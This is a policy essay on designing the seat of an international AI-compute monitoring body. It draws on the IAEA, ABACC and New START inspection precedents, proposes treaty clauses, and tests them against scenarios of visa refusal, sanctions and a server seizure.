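If founders cannot find a city that both powers fully trust, they could limit the city's control over the body. Nuclear inspections offer working examples. The IAEA stations some of its inspectors far from Vienna, Brazil and Argentina inspect each other through a small joint agency, and the United States and Russia inspected each other's missile bases for nine years without a headquarters.

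### Inspectors in Toronto and Tokyo

The IAEA has regional offices in Toronto and Tokyo, and a new inspector may start in either city or in Vienna, according to an IAEA vacancy notice. Inspectors travel about 100 days a year. They also rotate between divisions, partly to keep them impartial. The Tokyo office opened in 1984, mainly to help carry out Japan's safeguards agreement, and became a regional office in 1989, according to the UN Information Centre in Tokyo. The office supports resident and visiting inspectors and helps them handle short-notice inspections and last-minute changes of plan.

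The main benefit of regional offices for an AI monitoring body would be speed. A team from Vienna needs most of a day to reach a data centre in Texas or Guizhou, and the draft by Scher and colleagues gives an inspected state only 24 hours to let a team in. Offices in Canada and Singapore, whose governments have signed the Finnish and Norwegian call, would leave teams some hours to spare. They would also protect fieldwork from trouble with the main host, because an inspector who could not enter Austria could still work from Singapore.

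Each office would need its own agreement with its host, as the renewable energy agency's three offices do, and its own guards and secure network. Each would also be another place from which files could be stolen. The body could limit how much a thief could take by sending an office only the files for inspections under way and deleting them when the inspections end.

The IAEA has regional offices in Toronto and Tokyo, but it still depends on Vienna. Its governing board and most of its analysts are there, and the regional offices could not run the agency for long without them. An AI treaty could at least let the head of a regional office order inspections after, say, 24 hours without contact with headquarters.

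### A joint agency in Rio de Janeiro

Brazil and Argentina both ran secret uranium enrichment programmes under military governments. In 1991 they created a joint agency, ABACC, to check that neither was making nuclear weapons. By 1992 it had opened its headquarters in Rio de Janeiro and carried out its first inspections, according to ABACC's own history. Argentina therefore accepted an inspectorate based in Brazil, the country it most wanted to watch.

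Balanced staffing made this easier. Each government appoints two of the four members of the agency's governing commission, and the top job alternates every year between an Argentine and a Brazilian. Inspectors from each country visit the other's plants. In August 2025, for example, ABACC taught 12 Brazilian inspectors about the surveillance systems in Argentine plants. According to its news page, it trained ten new Argentine inspectors in Buenos Aires in October 2026. It also keeps a liaison office there.

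This design is cheap because most of the inspectors work for the two national nuclear authorities and join the agency only for missions. It is also quick because the countries are neighbours. The drawback is that each side's experts see the inside of the other's plants. An AI version would show Chinese engineers how American companies run their data centres, and American engineers how Chinese companies run theirs. It would also rely on borrowed staff, who caused so much trouble in Iraq, although here both sides would know whose employees they were admitting.

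The United States and China would find the arrangement hard to copy. Brazil and Argentina had spent years building trust first, and their presidents had visited each other's enrichment plants in 1987 and 1988. The IAEA also inspects both countries under an agreement it signed with them and ABACC in December 1991. It might have found something that ABACC's inspectors missed or ignored, but no outside inspectorate could do the same for AI.

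The staffing rule is easier to copy than the choice of seat. A body in Vienna or Geneva could have Chinese inspectors lead visits to American data centres and Americans lead visits to Chinese ones, with an inspector from a third country on every team. That would give each country a direct view of the other's data centres without keeping the body's files in either country.

### New START, without a headquarters

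New START, a treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons from February 2011 to February 2026, had no secretariat. Government employees carried out the inspections, and a joint commission was supposed to meet at least twice a year to settle problems. Each side could make 18 short-notice visits a year, ten to bases with deployed weapons and eight to places that held only non-deployed systems, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. At a missile base, the inspectors picked one missile and counted its warheads. The inspected side could cover the warheads to hide their design, as long as the number remained clear.

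New START's monitoring system worked well for nine years. By early 2020 the United States and Russia had carried out 328 inspections and exchanged 19,852 notifications about their weapons, according to FAS's *A Decade After Signing, New START Treaty Is Working*. Excluding the four inspections in 2020, they averaged 36 a year, which was the treaty's combined limit, so both governments seem to have used every visit allowed.

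New START inspections stopped by agreement when the pandemic began, and they never resumed. In August 2022 Russia refused an American inspection, saying that sanctions and travel restrictions were keeping its own inspectors out of the United States. The State Department replied that the inspectors had visas, aircraft and open flight routes, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New START* (2023) found no public evidence that anyone had been turned away. Vladimir Putin suspended the treaty in February 2023, citing American support for Ukraine. That June the United States revoked the Russian inspectors' visas and the standing clearance for their aircraft. The US Department of State's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023) described this step as lawful and reversible.

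The United States then had to rely mainly on satellites and other intelligence. It was highly confident that Russia had not far exceeded the limit of 1,550 deployed warheads in 2024, but thought that Russia might have exceeded it by a small number for part of the year (US Department of State, *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty*, 2025). The treaty expired without a successor. In September 2026 the Kremlin said that talks on a replacement should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026).

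A headquarters would not have kept New START's inspections going, since the IAEA has one and Iran still keeps the agency's inspectors out. But the IAEA continues to report on Iran to its board, whereas under New START there were only two governments accusing each other. Losing inspections would be worse with AI, because satellites can count missile silos and find a large data centre but cannot show what its chips are computing.

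A treaty of this kind for AI would need no international budget beyond the cost of occasional meetings. It would also leave no central archive for a third country to steal from, though each power would hold the other's data. Its main weakness is coverage, since inspections between the United States and China would miss a large cluster in the Gulf or in India unless those countries joined. A network of bilateral treaties would also soon need a common office to keep track of it.

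FAS's *The Aftermath* considers it implausible that American, Russian or Chinese inspectors will visit one another's countries for nuclear arms control any time soon. It suggests that states could agree to monitor each other with satellites and other remote sensors instead. The AI equivalent might be power meters and cameras that send data to each government, but somebody would still have to enter the data centre to install and repair them.

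### Clauses to write in advance

The most practical design is probably a normal headquarters with regional offices, balanced teams and a treaty that provides for disputes with the host. The terms below are suggestions that only partly match the precedents.

| Clause | Possible terms | Nearest precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Immunities from the first day | Signatories apply them from signature, before the treaty enters into force | Austria's temporary immunities for the IAEA's preparatory commission |
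| Provisional seat | Five years on fixed terms, then a new decision | The same commission's move to Vienna before the final vote |
| Right to relocate | The Director-General can move work at once; the host must let staff, equipment and archives leave | The International Labour Organization's move to Montreal in 1940 |
| Reserve site | Daily copies of registers and reports, and about 20 staff | Estonia's servers in Luxembourg |
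| Payments and computing | Banks in two countries, six months' cash, two suppliers for essential services | The International Criminal Court's change of suppliers |
| Fast arbitration | Three arbitrators appointed in advance; a binding temporary order within 72 hours | The law of the sea tribunal's rulings on detained ships |

A clause granting immunities before the treaty enters into force is the easiest to agree on. International law lets signatories apply part of a treaty early, but some governments would first need to pass a statute to make their police and courts respect the immunities.

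A provisional seat would preserve the bargaining power that the IAEA's founders lost by moving to Vienna early. But no host will build a secure laboratory for a tenant that may leave in five years. The new body's founders could offer to repay part of the building cost if they left without good reason. They should also expect a provisional seat to last a long time, since the IAEA spent 22 years in a hotel meant to be its temporary headquarters.

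The value of a right to relocate depends on who can use it. If the council decided by consensus, as in the draft by Scher and colleagues, either the United States or China could block a relocation and keep the body in a hostile city. It would be safer to let the Director-General move the work for 90 days, and to let the council cancel the move only by consensus.

The International Labour Organization's wartime move shows why a body needs to settle its destination beforehand. In the summer of 1940, with Axis forces all around Switzerland, its director asked the United States to take in the organisation and was refused. About 40 staff then moved to McGill University in Montreal, where the organisation worked for the rest of the war. The International Criminal Court's members showed in 2026 that moving a meeting is much simpler.

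Cash reserves and backup suppliers would be expensive. A body with an annual budget of €100 million would need €50 million for a six-month reserve, and members that already pay the UN late might not provide it. Computing is even harder to duplicate. The body could run one test cluster on American chips and a smaller one on Chinese chips, so that the United States and China each had a machine they understood. But models often need to be adapted to run on different chips, and the US Commerce Department warned in 2025 that using Huawei's AI chips could breach American export rules. The body would need a written exemption before buying any Huawei chips.

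A 72-hour deadline for arbitration is much shorter than states are used to. When a country detains a foreign fishing boat, the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea must open its hearing within 15 days of the request and rule within 14 days after the hearing. This process takes about a month and is considered quick. Hosts might accept the shorter deadline if the order were temporary and a full hearing followed. They would also need a reason to obey the order, so each candidate host could be asked to deposit money in a bank abroad, which the body could use to pay its moving costs if the host ignored a ruling.

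The three cases below illustrate how much these measures would help. They involve an imaginary body with its headquarters in Vienna, regional offices in Toronto and Singapore, and a reserve site in Geneva, which is outside the EU. The times are rough estimates.

### Austria refuses visas to Chinese inspectors

In the first case, Austria gives in to American pressure, rejects six newly hired Chinese inspectors and cancels the visas of those already living in Vienna.

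A headquarters agreement could borrow a good rule for visiting inspectors from START I, the 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons. According to the text published by FAS, visas had to be valid for at least two years, and a government could object to an inspector only if that person was under indictment in its country, had a criminal conviction or had previously been expelled. But a government can revoke visas it has already issued, as the United States did in June 2023. The agreement should therefore give staff the right to enter and live in Austria on the body's own identity card, without a visa.

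If Austria ignored that right, the body would ask the arbitrators for an order and meanwhile send the Chinese inspectors to Singapore or Geneva. Visits to data centres would hardly be interrupted. The six recruits could also train in either city, but they would not be useful quickly. New IAEA inspectors take a six-month course, according to the IAEA's *Nuclear Safeguards Inspector (P3)*. The body could probably work like this for a year or more.

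China would lose trust sooner than that. If American analysts were still reading files in Vienna and their Chinese colleagues were not, China would have reason to stop sending data. Barring the Americans as well would treat both sides equally, but then a host could halt the analysis by refusing one side's visas. Moving the sensitive files to Geneva after 30 days would be better.

None of this helps if the inspected state refuses to admit inspectors. If the United States kept Chinese inspectors out of Texas, the body would be in the same position as American inspectors after August 2022, and China would probably respond in kind.

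### The United States sanctions the Director-General

In this case the body reports an undeclared training run by an American company, and the United States puts the body's Director-General on a sanctions list.

In the closest parallel, the United States sanctioned Tomoko Akane, president of the International Criminal Court, on 18 August 2026. AFP's *ICC says US sanctions 'flagrant attack' on court independence* (2026) reports that the court called this a "flagrant attack" on its independence. Seven weeks later Akane was still in office and promising that the court would carry out its full mandate. Her case suggests that sanctioning one leader does not stop an organisation, at least not quickly.

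American sanctions could still divide the body's staff. They bind US citizens wherever they live, so an American inspector in Vienna who worked for a sanctioned director might risk prosecution at home. A body with balanced staffing could lose its American staff this way. The treaty could let a deputy from another country take over contracts, payroll and the supervision of American staff as soon as sanctions on the director were announced. Unless Washington sanctioned the deputy too, the body could continue for years with that clause and a bank that did no business in America.

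A listing of the whole organisation, like the court's in October, would be much worse. An AI body with cash in euros and software it could run itself might last about a year. After that its test cluster would start to fall behind, because it could not buy new American chips. The body should not count on quick help from the EU's blocking statute, which the Dutch foreign minister has called the "nuclear option" (Quell 2026, *‘Piece by piece’*).

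The clauses would do little to help the director personally. Like the court's sanctioned officials, the director would probably lose bank accounts and online services. The body could pay a salary in cash and provide a house, but it could not make a bank accept the director as a customer. The body would also very likely lose access to American data centres, since a government willing to sanction its director would be unlikely to admit its inspectors.

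The threat may extend beyond the court. *US sanctions* (Anderson, 2026), an interview with the scholar Benjamin Thorne, suggests in its headline that Washington may see the court as an "institutional pilot", presumably for pressure on other organisations. That is speculation about motives, but an AI body's founders would be careless to ignore it.

### An Austrian court orders a server seized

In the last case, an AI company says that an employee of the body leaked its training code. A judge in Vienna orders bailiffs to seize the server that might hold proof of the leak.

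The headquarters agreement should keep the bailiffs out, and the body's own claims tribunal would give the Austrian government a good argument for having the seizure order lifted. The risk is greater if the server is in a rented hall, because the owner may let the bailiffs in. The agreement should therefore cover every rack the body uses, and the rental contract should require the landlord to call the body and the foreign ministry before admitting anyone. Arbitrators could order Austria to return the server, but they could not overrule an Austrian judge. If the judge refused to release it, Austria would be in breach of the agreement and the server might stay in a court storeroom for months.

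If the bailiffs took the chip register, inspectors could probably use it again within a day by restoring the daily copy from Geneva and re-entering at most a day's changes. Digital fingerprints stored in both cities would show that the copy matched the original. The test cluster is too expensive to duplicate in full, so if the bailiffs took part of it, tests of new models might stop for weeks or months.

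Encryption would protect the files on a server that was switched off, especially if no single holder had the whole key. A running server is more exposed because it keeps the keys it is using in memory, and a skilled technician who reached it before it shut down might copy them. The body could fit the racks with switches that cut the power if anyone forced a rack open. That would protect the data but could lose unsaved work, and a faulty switch could cause the same loss without a break-in.
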